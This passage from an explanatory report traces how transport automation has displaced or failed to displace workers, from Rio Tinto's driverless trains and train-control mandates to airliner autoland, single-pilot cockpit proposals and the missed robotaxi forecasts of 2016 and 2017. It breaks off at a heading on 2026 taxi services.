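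Neighbouring mining companies own similar railways but did not follow Rio Tinto in automating them. In 2016 BHP had no immediate plans for driverless trains and Fortescue had none at all. Roy Hill had just opened a new railway, which should have been easier to automate than Rio Tinto's old one, but its rolling-stock manager was not yet convinced of the return on investment. These companies were judging Rio Tinto's project when it was late and over budget, and its later success may have changed their assessment. The Mining and Energy Union says other operators are now licensing AutoHaul.

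### What happened to Rio Tinto's drivers

When Rio Tinto announced AutoHaul in 2012, it said that automation would help with a shortage of skilled workers and that it expected total employment to grow. Costa later said the idea was that nobody would lose a job. Some older drivers left, and the company needed to keep enough of the others for shunting and recovery.

The union's account is less favourable. In a speech, *Rio Tinto Autohaul in the Pilbara*, the union's Western Australian president, Busson (2019), calls the goal of avoiding forced redundancies admirable. But he says managers offered too little retraining beforehand and left drivers in remote buildings with little to do except wait for trains that needed resetting. Workers also suspected that managers were using disciplinary procedures to push people out without redundancy pay. The union brought an unprecedented number of unfair-dismissal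 cases over two years, which suggests conflict, although filing a case does not prove that a dismissal was unfair.

Both accounts could be true, since a company can avoid formal redundancies and still treat people badly. Neither is evidence that the union delayed the trains.

### Why open main lines are harder

A metro can seal its track, and a mining company can rely on remoteness. A main line runs through towns and across public roads, so a driverless train there needs a much better substitute for the driver's eyes. How far ahead it must see depends on its speed:

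braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A passenger train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, a plausible rate, needs about 1,400 metres to stop from 160 km/h but only 88 metres from 40 km/h, because stopping distance increases with the square of speed. To stop in time, the faster train would need a sensor that could recognise a person well over a kilometre away, possibly in fog or round a bend.

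Human drivers can't do that either, so a regulator could reasonably require a machine only to match them. But the engineers who automated line 1 in Paris had to build a system that did better than a driver in every respect. If regulators apply that standard to main lines, sensors will have to meet it in all weathers and at full speed.

Divided ownership is another difficulty. Rio Tinto paid for the track, trains and signals, and kept all the gains. In much of Europe, one organisation owns the track and many companies run trains on it. A train company would save drivers' wages, while the track owner might have to pay for radio equipment and crossing detectors. The owner would gain little from this equipment until many of the companies had fitted their trains to use it.

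Countries also use incompatible signalling systems. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is meant to replace them, but a train may have to work with both old and new for decades. Fast passenger trains and slow freight share many lines, so one stranded train can delay dozens of others. If a coupling or brake hose fails far from a depot, someone has to walk along the train to find the fault.

Freight companies would also save less than metros do by removing crews. Dale Lewis, a former strategy director at the American railway CSX, told Undark that a train can carry up to 300 truckloads across the United States with seven two-person crews. That is about 21 truckloads for each crew member's shift, so labour is already a small part of the cost of moving each load.

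### Automatic driving in Europe, Japan and China

Most self-driving main-line trains run at GoA2, like those on the Elizabeth line. Thameslink trains have run this way through central London since 2018. On the Beijing–Zhangjiakou line in China, trains drive themselves at up to 350 km/h while a driver monitors them. Trains can therefore be controlled automatically at very high speeds, but replacing the person who watches the track is not yet routine.

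In Hamburg, four suburban trains began automatic operation in October 2021. A driver stays aboard whenever they carry passengers, although press reports called them driverless. They run without a driver only when turning round empty. In 2018 Undark reported that Germany planned an automated passenger line by 2021 and France by 2023. Germany met its date, but with trains that still needed drivers, and the French research project ended without a driverless service.

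Japan has gone a little further. On the Kashii Line in Fukuoka, the railway company JR Kyushu has replaced the driver with an attendant, who sits in the front cab, watches for obstacles and can stop the train. Japanese railways call this GoA2.5. Every train still needs an attendant, as it would under the London proposal.

European companies and researchers have been testing higher grades. The table gives four of the trials from 2025 and 2026.

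| Trial | What ran | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Kopidlno–Dolní Bousov, Czech Republic, from April 2025 | A self-driving passenger train on a 24 km rural line | Driver aboard |
| Betuweroute, Netherlands, from October 2025 | A freight locomotive with wagons, at GoA2 and GoA4 | No commercial cargo |
| Hengelo–Enschede, Netherlands, reported in August 2026 | A GoA4 train among ordinary traffic and in the yards | No passengers; remote driver as a backup |
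| AutomatedTrain, Germany, 2026 | Trains driving to and from their parking tracks at GoA4 | No passengers; at most 40 km/h |

The Czech train was the only one of the four to carry passengers. DW's *Europe's first driverless train launched in Czech Republic* (2025) called it driverless, but Czech law requires a driver aboard, according to Ground News' *The first autonomous train that will carry passengers has departed from Kopidlno*. By early October 2025 the train had covered more than 3,000 km with passengers. Its developer, AŽD, recorded no faults in the software or controls and said the train stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep.

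The Czech train's 3,000 km is only about 125 trips along the line. When a test produces no failures, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate at three divided by the distance covered, so the train could still have a fault every 1,000 km. By comparison, Rio Tinto's trains had covered more than 30 million km without drivers by 2022.

In the Dutch passenger-train trial, engineers dealt with one of the signalling problems by using ETCS equipment with a translation module so that the train could follow the country's older signals, according to *D38.4* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research programme. The train moved between yard and platforms, ran along the main line, and coupled and uncoupled. According to Trackopedia's *ProRail launches one-year ATO test on Betuweroute*, the freight trial was meant to last a year and used wagons of different weights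 because weight affects braking.

The German trial began with parking because those trips are slow and carry nobody. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes the trial as showing that GoA4 is technically achievable on an open network. That is true for parking, but Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalisation programme, gives a speed limit of 40 km/h for the task. At that speed, a train needs to detect obstacles at less than a tenth of the distance required at 160 km/h. Driverless parking could still be useful because drivers are currently paid to do it.

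### Positive train control, deployed because Congress required it

American railways have been much slower to automate driving, but they have installed automatic braking across a large network because the law required it. In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress ordered railways to install an automatic braking system called positive train control (PTC) on main lines carrying passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

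PTC works out a train's position and compares it with a digital map of speed limits, signals and work zones. If the driver doesn't slow down in time, it applies the brakes. It can prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering work zones or taking a wrongly set switch. It does not drive the train or detect a car stuck on a crossing.

Railways had little commercial reason to buy positive train control (PTC). In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national safety regulator, estimated that PTC would cost about twenty times as much as the accidents it would prevent. Safety investigators had been asking for such a system since around 1970, nearly four decades before the law that required it.

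The law set a deadline of 31 December 2015, which most railways were going to miss. They warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals if operating without PTC became illegal. Congress could hardly enforce the deadline without stopping much of the country's rail traffic, and in October 2015 it extended the date to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed the equipment but not finished testing it.

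Positive train control (PTC) was not working on all 57,536 required miles until December 2020, twelve years after the law that mandated it and five years after the first deadline. Freight railways spent more than $10 billion on it and commuter railways about $4 billion, for a combined cost of around $250,000 per mile.

Several things caused the delay. Locomotives from one railway often run on another's track, so dozens of companies needed compatible equipment. Only a few suppliers could make it, and the software was immature. Railways also had to obtain radio frequencies and put up more than 20,000 antenna poles. In 2013 the communications regulator halted that construction for about a year while it settled how to consult Native American tribes about the sites. Commuter railways had trouble finding the money.

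The law therefore removed the biggest obstacle, which was that PTC was not profitable to install, but the engineering and permits still took twelve years. Without the law, most of those miles would probably still lack PTC.

### The dispute over two-person crews

Most American freight trains have two workers, an engineer who drives and a conductor who handles paperwork, switches and problems along the train. As on the New York subway, the immediate dispute is about removing the conductor. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. It made exceptions, mainly for small railways, and allowed others to apply to run trains with one.

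The rule took effect that June, and railways challenged it in a federal appeals court. The FRA had first proposed a two-person rule in 2016, abandoned it in 2019, and started again after a court overturned that decision in 2021. Forecasts of crew sizes over ten years should allow for further reversals.

The railways argue that positive train control now guards against many of the mistakes a conductor might have caught. They would prefer conductors to work from trucks and drive to whichever train needs help. They also point to Europe, where freight trains commonly run with only a driver. Those trains are usually much shorter, however, so a lone driver has less train to inspect after a fault.

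The unions reply that a conductor can deal with a broken coupling at once, clear a blocked crossing and help in an emergency. Their strongest example is Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a parked oil train with a one-person crew rolled into the town in 2013 and killed 47 people. The driver had set too few handbrakes before leaving for the night. A second person might have noticed, but the accident also involved a poorly maintained locomotive and weak company procedures.

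Accident data don't settle whether one-person crews are more or less dangerous than two-person crews, and the FRA admitted when it proposed its rule in 2016 that it had no reliable statistics on the question. Few American freight trains run with one person, and those that do are mostly slower trains on small railways, so a simple comparison of accident rates would partly measure those differences. A fair test would remove the conductor from some trains on a route with PTC and keep one on similar trains, but the two-person rule makes such a trial difficult.

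Repealing the rule might not change crew sizes quickly. Lewis told Undark that even with legal permission, a railway would have to negotiate with each union. The unions kept firemen in the cab for more than two decades after diesel engines, which have no fire to tend, replaced steam.

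## Automatic landing: in service since 1965, seldom used, and no substitute for pilots

Many airliners can land themselves, but pilots still make almost all landings by hand. Engineers developed automatic landing for fog, when pilots can't see the runway. That is a much narrower job than replacing a pilot, and most airports need automatic landing on only a few days a year.

### What each early landing automated

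On 23 August 1937, a US Army transport plane descended and landed in Ohio without help from its crew, guided by five radio beacons around the airfield. Air & Space Magazine's *The First Autolanding* calls this the first known automatic landing. The Army did not pursue the idea.

Britain began a longer research programme in 1945, when it started setting up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit. *The development of Automatic Landing* (Easson, 2011) is a history of the unit by a scientist who worked there in the 1950s. The unit's complete system, including an automatic throttle, first landed a small transport aircraft on 3 July 1950. By October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings, and in 1961 the Royal Air Force accepted the system for its Vulcan bombers.

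Several airlines claim to have been the first to use automatic landing, and which one was first depends on what the system did and in what weather. The dates in the table come from *The first autoland in commercial service*, a discussion on a pilots' forum.

| Date | Aircraft | What happened | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1962 | Caravelle | First automatic landing by a jet airliner | Test flight |
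| June 1965 | Trident, British European Airways (BEA) | First automatic flare with passengers | Fair weather |
| February 1967 | Boeing 727, Pan American | First landing with passengers in which the system controlled pitch, roll and yaw | Equipment approved only for ordinary visibility |
| January 1969 | Caravelle, Air Inter | First automatic landing with passengers in thick fog | Visibility of 200 m, cloud at 20 m |
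| 1972 | Trident, BEA | Approval to land in visibility of 200 m | |
| 1975 | Trident, British Airways | Approval for still lower visibility | |

Automatic landing is usually said to have entered service with a Trident flight on 10 June 1965. The trade notice *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) reports that the flight carried eighty passengers to Heathrow, a week after British certifiers had approved the system. But the Trident did not make a fully automatic touchdown with passengers until May 1967.

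Automatic landing became useful to passengers only when it worked in fog. According to The Flight Detective's *Which airline made the world's first autoland in passenger service*, the Air Inter flight of 9 January 1969 carried 56 people to Paris Orly. Air Inter made seven more automatic landings in similar conditions that day.

Automatic landing was therefore technically feasible in clear weather by 1950, and in fog with passengers aboard by 1969. None of these flights showed that an airliner could operate without pilots, because a crew always set up the landing, monitored it and was ready to take over.

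### How an airliner lands itself

The aircraft follows two radio beams from the instrument landing system (ILS), which has transmitters beside the runway and beyond its far end. One beam, the localiser, marks the runway's centreline, and the other, the glide slope, marks the correct angle of descent. Each beam consists of two overlapping signals. If the aircraft receives one signal more strongly than the other, it is off to that signal's side, and the autopilot steers it back.

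Early versions of the ILS were not accurate enough to guide an aircraft all the way to the ground. The British researchers laid magnetic cables along the approach to give better left-right guidance, and built a radio altimeter that could detect height differences of two feet. Cables were impractical for most airports, but by the early 1960s improved antennas had made them unnecessary.

A modern automatic landing goes roughly like this.

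1. The pilots select the runway's radio beams, lower the wheels and flaps, and engage the autopilot and automatic throttle.
2. The autopilot follows the two beams down towards the runway.
3. At about 50 feet, the system stops following the glide slope and uses the radio altimeter instead. It raises the nose and closes the throttle.
4. If a crosswind has made the aircraft fly at an angle, the system turns the nose to line up with the runway.
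5. After touchdown, the system follows the localiser along the centreline until the pilots take over.

Regulators categorize these approaches by how little the pilots can see. The decision height is the lowest height at which pilots may continue without seeing the runway or its lights. The runway visual range is how far they can see along the runway. The table gives traditional limits, which vary slightly between countries and have changed over time.

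| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft | About 550 m |
| II | 100 ft | About 300 m |
| IIIA | Below 100 ft, or none | About 200 m |
| IIIB | Below 50 ft, or none | About 50 m |

In Category I, the pilots see the runway early enough to land by hand. In the lowest-visibility Category III conditions, they may see almost nothing before touchdown, so the automatic landing system has to keep working even if part of it fails.

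The Trident had three separate autopilot channels. If one channel's output differed from that of the other two, the system disconnected it and continued. It also disconnected healthy channels over small differences until engineers widened the tolerance. The VC10, another British airliner, had two channels that monitored themselves. French certifiers approved the Caravelle for Category IIIA with only one channel, partly because it landed slowly and needed little pitch change in the flare.

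### Proving a rate of one fatal failure in ten million landings

British certifiers aimed for a system that would cause no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings, about a tenth of the rate for landings by pilots at the time. In 1961 the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, issued a working document on automatic landing that became the basis for the international visibility categories.

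Nobody could prove such a rate by counting successful landings. By the rule of three used earlier for the Czech train's test runs, proving a rate of one in ten million would take 30 million landings without a fatal failure. The Trident had made just over 50,000 automatic landings in service by 1980, or about 3,300 a year since 1965. At that pace, the test would have taken about 9,000 years.

Engineers instead calculated the rate from the reliability of the parts. Suppose one autopilot channel fails on average once in 1,000 hours, and a failure is dangerous only in the last 30 seconds of a landing (both numbers are illustrative):

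chance that one channel fails = 30 seconds ÷ 1,000 hours ≈ 1 in 120,000

chance that two of three fail = 3 × (1 ÷ 120,000)² ≈ 1 in 4.8 billion

A single channel would miss the target by a factor of more than eighty if every failure were fatal, whereas three channels would meet it easily. But the result for three channels holds only if they fail independently. If they share a power supply or a design mistake, one fault could disable all three. The Trident's channels therefore had no common elements. An engineer who maintained the fleet recalls that the aircraft also needed fully separate electrical supplies, and that each gyroscope cost £3,000, enough to buy a small house.

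An automatic landing system can land badly in an unusual wind even when nothing in it fails. Airbus's *Autoland Tests* (2023) lists weight, balance, wind, altitude and runway slope among the many factors that affect how engineers tune the system. Airbus has to fly a very large number of approaches, and certifies the system both with all engines working and with one shut down. Manufacturers also check a computer simulation against the test flights, then use it to test far more combinations of conditions than they could fly.

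BEA ordered development of an automatic landing system in 1959, carried passengers with it in 1965, and obtained approval for Category IIIA in 1972. The aircraft could already flare automatically by 1965, and much of the remaining work was to show that it would do so reliably when the pilots couldn't see.

### How often airliners land automatically

Pilots usually estimate that around 1% of airliner landings are automatic. Comprehensive statistics seem to be lacking, as russ_watters found when asking for them in the physics forum thread *Discover the Latest Airliner Autoland Statistics*. According to that thread, US airlines report their automatic landing attempts to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the cargo airline FedEx requires a practice automatic landing every 30 days.

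A rough calculation supports the 1% figure. If an aircraft lands four times a day and makes one practice automatic landing every 30 days, one in 120 of its landings is automatic, or 0.8%. For an aircraft that lands twice a day, the share is 1.7%. Automatic landings in fog raise the overall share, but some airliners are not equipped for automatic landing, which lowers it.

Even the Trident, which was designed for automatic landing, used it for a minority of its landings. BEA bought 65 Tridents. If each made 1,000 landings a year for ten years (an illustrative assumption), the 50,000 automatic landings would be about 8% of the total.

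### Why pilots still land by hand

Automatic landing slows down a busy airport. An aircraft or vehicle near the ILS antennas can reflect the radio signals and bend the beam, so in low visibility controllers keep traffic out of protected areas around the antennas. An arriving aircraft has to clear the area before the next one gets close, so controllers leave a wider gap. At 140 knots, widening the gap from four nautical miles to six cuts the landing rate from 35 an hour to 23.

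Controllers don't normally protect these areas in good weather. Pilots can still make an automatic landing, but they have to watch for a disturbed beam. In November 2011 an aircraft taking off from Munich disturbed the localiser beam, and a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 making an automatic landing behind it ran off the runway, with no injuries.

BEA wanted automatic landing mainly to keep domestic flights into Heathrow running in fog. A contributor to *The development of Automatic Landing* points out the irony that British Airways now delays or cancels those same flights first, because fog reduces the capacity of what has become a very crowded airport. Fog has also become rarer since British cities stopped burning so much coal. In France, high-speed trains took most of the passengers from Air Inter's Paris–Lyon route, which had suffered from fog at both ends.

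Strong winds rule out automatic landing on many days when it would otherwise be available. A typical airliner's crosswind limit for an automatic landing is about 20 to 25 knots, well below the limit for a manual landing. The lower limit matters little in fog, which usually forms in light winds, but the system is unavailable in some of the weather that makes landing hardest.

The runway, aircraft and crew all need approval too. Many runways have an ILS that is good enough only for Category I. Britain did not install its first Category III equipment until 1968, three years after a Trident first flared automatically with passengers aboard. In 1981, a US presidential task force was still recommending that airports upgrade their equipment to keep pace with aircraft that could land themselves. An airline also has to train its pilots and maintain the system to a stricter standard, which may not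 be worthwhile if its airports seldom have fog.

Some airlines instead use a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a transparent screen so that the pilot can follow it while looking for the runway. With it, trained pilots can land by hand in visibility that would once have required an automatic landing. Between 1975 and 1980, British researchers studied cheaper ways to land in fog, including manual landings from a decision height of 50 feet. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, notes that recent rule changes give airlines more credit for such vision systems.

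Some operators paid for automatic landing and then cut back on it or stopped using it. The VC10 had made 3,500 automatic landings by 1974, when its operator cut back on them for economic reasons. The Vulcan bomber no longer needed automatic landing once submarines took over Britain's nuclear deterrent. A retired airman who later visited a Vulcan cockpit found that its pilot didn't know what the automatic landing switches were for.

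### Why automatic landing did not remove a pilot

Automatic landing handles only the last few minutes of a flight. The pilots still choose and set up the approach, and decide whether to abandon it. During the rest of the flight, they deal with weather, traffic, equipment failures and sick passengers. Even if every landing were automatic, an airline would need just as many pilots in the cockpit.

Automatic landing can also increase the crew's work. In fog, one pilot typically watches the instruments while the other looks for the runway lights, and both must know what to do if an autopilot channel fails at 50 feet. They need extra training for this, and the airline still pays both salaries. It recovers the cost of the equipment through fewer diversions and cancellations.

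By contrast, airlines did eliminate the flight engineer. This third crew member sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure from a large panel of dials and switches. The work lasted the whole flight, and eliminating the job required a new cockpit. Manufacturers automated routine adjustments, simplified the controls, and put the remaining information on screens that the pilots could see. Computers monitored the systems for faults and displayed a warning only when something needed attention.

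### How the flight engineer's job ended

American unions and airlines argued over crew size from 1947 to 1981, according to *The third man* (Komons, 1987), an official history published by the FAA. For part of that time, federal rules required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. Later rules were based on the crew's workload instead of the aircraft's weight.

Jets with two pilots and no flight engineer entered US service in the mid-1960s. The Boeing 737 followed later that decade, but union opposition kept a third person in some of its cockpits. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly the aircraft with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Labour opposition seems to have been what prevented United from using two-person crews during those years, because other airlines were already flying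 the same aircraft with two.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, defends the period of three-person crews. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* says the third person provided extra eyes and hands if a pilot fell ill or the workload became too high. ALPA also says Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. But the FAA had certified the aircraft for a minimum of two.

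In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of an existing airliner, for two pilots. ALPA objected strongly, and in March 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a three-person task force to decide whether that aircraft and the next generation of airliners, including the Boeing 757 and 767, would be safe without a third crew member.

The task force's members had 120 days, during which they held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits, tried simulators and reviewed the accident record. Their findings are in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

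Supporters of the third crew member argued that two pilots could become overloaded, that automated equipment was less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and that a third person watching for other aircraft would help avoid collisions. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with too little to do would become bored and distract the others. They also pointed to the safety record. In 1980, aircraft with two-person crews made up about 24% of the US scheduled fleet and accounted for 42% of passenger departures. US airlines operated more than four million flights that year without a fatal accident.

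The safety studies conflicted. Boeing concluded that jets with two-person crews were safer, but a critic at Western Airlines said Boeing had left out accidents in a way that favoured two-person crews. A 1969 study by United and ALPA found that a third crew member noticed significantly more traffic and significantly more missed procedures. Pilots' opinions depended on experience, and those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe.

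McLucas and his colleagues unanimously decided that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that safety did not justify adding a third. They concluded the same about the new Boeing and Airbus designs, provided the aircraft passed certification. They rejected the idea that unions cared only about jobs or manufacturers only about profit. They said the distractions pilots complained about were real, but the solution was to keep unnecessary work out of the cockpit.

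Airlines then moved quickly. According to a recollection in *UAL Thinking*, another pilots' forum discussion, Boeing had designed the 767 mainly for a three-person cockpit crew, and customers asked to switch to the two-person cockpit at a cost of about $500,000 per aircraft. If, for illustration, each aircraft would otherwise have needed five flight engineers at $50,000 a year each, an airline would have recovered the cost in two years.

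Airlines still needed flight engineers after 1981 because they kept older aircraft in service for decades. A few operators paid for a retrofit. FedEx, for instance, put two-person cockpits in many of its DC-10s from around 2000. But most airlines reduced their number of three-person cockpits only by retiring aircraft, even though nearly all new airliners had two-person cockpits.

The task force could draw on some fifteen years of airline service with two-person crews, but there is no comparable record of large airliners flying with one pilot.

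### The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have begun with a partial change, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls extended minimum-crew operations. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one could sleep for part of the cruise. According to Travel Tomorrow, a travel news site, Airbus and Dassault applied to the agency between 2019 and 2022 and hoped to start around 2027 or 2028. AviTrader, a trade publication, lists the Airbus A350 as a candidate and the Boeing 787 and 777X as possible candidates.

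The proposal is mainly for long flights, which now carry three or four pilots so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. If two pilots could take turns at the controls, an airline could do without the extra pilots. Airbus presents the change as a way for crews to organise their time better during the cruise.

European rules already allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the other takes charge. The proposal would extend the time with one pilot in charge to between two and two and a half hours, and the resting pilot might be in a separate compartment.

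EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as current practice. A team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre interviewed manufacturers, surveyed the industry and tested crews in A320 and A350 simulators. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the results.

Illness is the most obvious danger of solo flying. The researchers estimate that a pilot aged 55 to 65 has about a one in a million chance, probably per flight hour, of sudden and complete incapacitation. If, for illustration, airlines made a million long flights a year with four hours of solo flying on each, about four pilots a year would become incapacitated while alone at the controls.

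When a pilot becomes incapacitated, a colleague in the next seat notices in about 90 seconds on average, and can also see sweating or confusion and ask what is wrong. Cameras, heart-rate monitors and other sensors are not yet as good at detecting incapacitation, and pilots may reject some of them as too intrusive. A system that looks for odd control inputs wouldn't help much in cruise, when a pilot may not need to touch the controls for a long time.

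Waking the other pilot would not immediately restore a two-person crew. Grogginess after sleep can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. In the simulators, pilots found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period during an emergency, and crews had trouble working as a team again. The tests did not show that grogginess worsened the pilots' performance, but few people took part.

Checking for mistakes may be the hardest part of a pilot's work to replace. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the choice until the other pilot returned. Software can check predictable steps, such as whether the pilot has entered a valid altitude, but Rutten and colleagues concluded that current technology could not check every decision.

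Toilet breaks are another problem with leaving one pilot alone at the controls. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, about as long as the planned solo periods, and the solo pilot would have to stay strapped in. A pilot who couldn't wait would have to hand control to a colleague who might still be half asleep.

Rutten and colleagues also doubted the economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and the researchers expected little saving in return, assuming that limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. Manufacturers presumably expect regulators to relax those limits eventually, because otherwise many long flights would still need the extra pilots.

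### The regulator's answer and the position in 2026

In June 2025 EASA accepted that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". That is weaker than finding the idea unsafe. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of their planned systems for handovers between pilots, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those systems would work.

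The agency had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported that January in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop what it calls a smart cockpit, which would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. Airlines would first use it with two pilots, and the agency would consider smaller crews only if data from normal flights showed the technology improved safety.

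This gradual approach provides part of the proof needed, because two-pilot flights could show how often the equipment misses a drowsy pilot or raises a false alarm, though they can't fully show what happens when a pilot is alone. It also delays any saving, since airlines would have to buy the smart cockpit while still paying both pilots.

Pilots' unions oppose single-pilot airliners regardless of the equipment. FLYER, a British aviation magazine, reports that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, took the study as a sign that plans for single-pilot airliners had stalled for now. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined a campaign led by ALPA and its international counterpart to keep two pilots in every passenger cockpit. "One pilot means no backup," said Sara Nelson, who chairs the federation's aviation section, in the federation's *Aviation workers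 unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

The unions also have jobs to protect, and in 1981 a task force rejected their safety argument for a third crew member. This time, the regulator's own study supports their main objection. Even if every pilots' union dropped its opposition, EASA would still lack the evidence it needs, so certification is the obstacle for now. The unions could become the obstacle later, as they were at United in the 1970s.

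Regulators are still encouraging more cockpit automation. In 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck technology, according to AVweb, an aviation news site. That September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards specific AI requirements for different parts of aviation. EASA's safety plan schedules most of the AI rules for 2027 and the rest for 2028. Those rules could help manufacturers certify a smart cockpit, but they don't permit an airline to remove a pilot.

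The United States also tightened its rules for some small jets. In September 2026, the FAA ended a forty-year-old exemption that let qualified pilots fly certain Cessna Citation 500-series jets alone, although the design normally required two pilots. The change affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (aero.de, 2026) attributes the decision to widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents.

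These jets are a poor test of a future Airbus cockpit, because many are decades old and lack its automation. But their record shows that pilots may not follow the strict conditions under which a regulator lets them fly alone, a problem that a simulator study can miss.

### Emergency landing systems for small aircraft

Small private aircraft often have only one pilot, and the passengers may not know how to land. In May 2020 the FAA certified an emergency landing system from the avionics company Garmin on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding.

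The system chooses an airport by comparing distance, weather, runway length and remaining fuel. It flies there around terrain and bad weather, announces the emergency by radio, and tells the passengers what is happening. It then lowers the wheels and flaps, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. The runway doesn't need an ILS because the system navigates by satellite and measures the aircraft's height with a radio altimeter.

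Garmin's system does much more of a pilot's work than automatic landing on an airliner, where the crew chooses the airport and configures the aircraft. In a narrow sense, it can replace the pilot for the rest of the flight. But it may request that controllers and other aircraft clear the way, and it doesn't have to keep to a timetable or take the passengers to their destination.

The system first landed a plane in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system took over and landed it safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to the operator, the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but chose to let the system finish rather than intervene.

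The system is much easier to justify than one that replaces an airline pilot, because the alternative is so much worse. If it crashed once in every hundred landings, it would be catastrophic on routine airline flights. But if the only pilot had collapsed and nobody else aboard could fly, it would still save 99 out of every 100 flights that would otherwise probably have crashed. An airliner already has a second pilot as a backup, so a new system has to be extremely reliable to improve on the crew.

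Garmin's system spread to several other new models within a few years, including Daher's TBM 940 turboprop, the Cirrus Vision Jet and, in 2025, Cirrus's piston-engined SR series. Owners of some older King Airs can retrofit it. No pilot loses a job when an owner buys the system, so unions have had little reason to object. That probably helped, but the system would have had an advantage even if pilots' jobs had been at risk, because its safety case was easier to make and it needed no new airport equipment.

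## Driverless taxis: forecasts missed, then growth city by city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened the first driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. That was 39 years after Kobe's driverless metro opened. But since 2023, driverless taxis have spread from city to city far faster than driverless metros did.

### The forecasts of 2016 and 2017

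*Driverless cars in London*, a research paper for the London Assembly (Lewis, 2026), reports that a minivan did about 98% of its own steering on a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego in 1995. Removing the human driver entirely took another 25 years, even on the wide, dry streets of suburban Phoenix.

Carmakers expected driverless cars to arrive sooner than they did. In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 (Fortune, 2016), "without the need for a single touch, including the charging" (Inverse). BMW Group (2016) promised fully autonomous driving by 2021 with its partners Intel and Mobileye. Bosch and Daimler (2017) planned a production-ready system for driverless cars in cities by the start of the 2020s. General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would launch fleets of driverless taxis in several dense cities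 in 2019 (The Star, 2017).

| Company | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Coast-to-coast drive with no human input by the end of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline; a small taxi service began in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car | Missed |
| BMW | Fully autonomous driving by 2021 | In 2024 BMW began selling a system that lets the driver look away in slow motorway traffic | Missed |
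| Daimler | Driverless system for city streets by the start of the 2020s | Trial in San Jose with safety drivers; Daimler and Bosch gave up joint work on robotaxis in 2021 | Missed |
| General Motors | Driverless taxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from June 2022 | Three years late |

BMW missed its forecast even on a generous reading. Intel (2016) described the goal as "highly and fully automated driving", which could include a car that sometimes needs its driver, but BMW was three years late with such a car.

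These companies were also pitching driverless cars to investors, and a launch date several years away would have made the pitch much less attractive. GM's president told investors that each driverless car might eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, compared with about $30,000 for an ordinary car.

### Two different mistakes

Tesla, BMW and Daimler misjudged when their own technology would work. Their dates look better as forecasts for the whole industry, because Waymo was carrying the public without drivers by late 2020. A forecast made in 2017 that the first company would do this at the start of the next decade would have been right.

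GM made the same mistake about its technology, but it also misjudged what would happen next, saying it saw deployment in "quarters, not years". Waymo's expansion took years. After opening in Phoenix, Waymo waited nearly three years for California's regulator to approve round-the-clock commercial service across San Francisco, in August 2023. It reached half a million paid rides a week only in 2026, more than five years after the technology first worked in public.

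By then, a forecaster could also have become too pessimistic. Just after the California decision, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* that the cars could not handle "edge cases", rare situations missing from their training data. He cited a car stuck in wet concrete and ten others that stalled in the street after losing their connection. He also objected that every driverless car relied on a person somewhere who could help. Waymo's cars still do, but his objection did not account for how quickly a service can grow with remote helpers if each one looks after many cars.

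### The services in 2026

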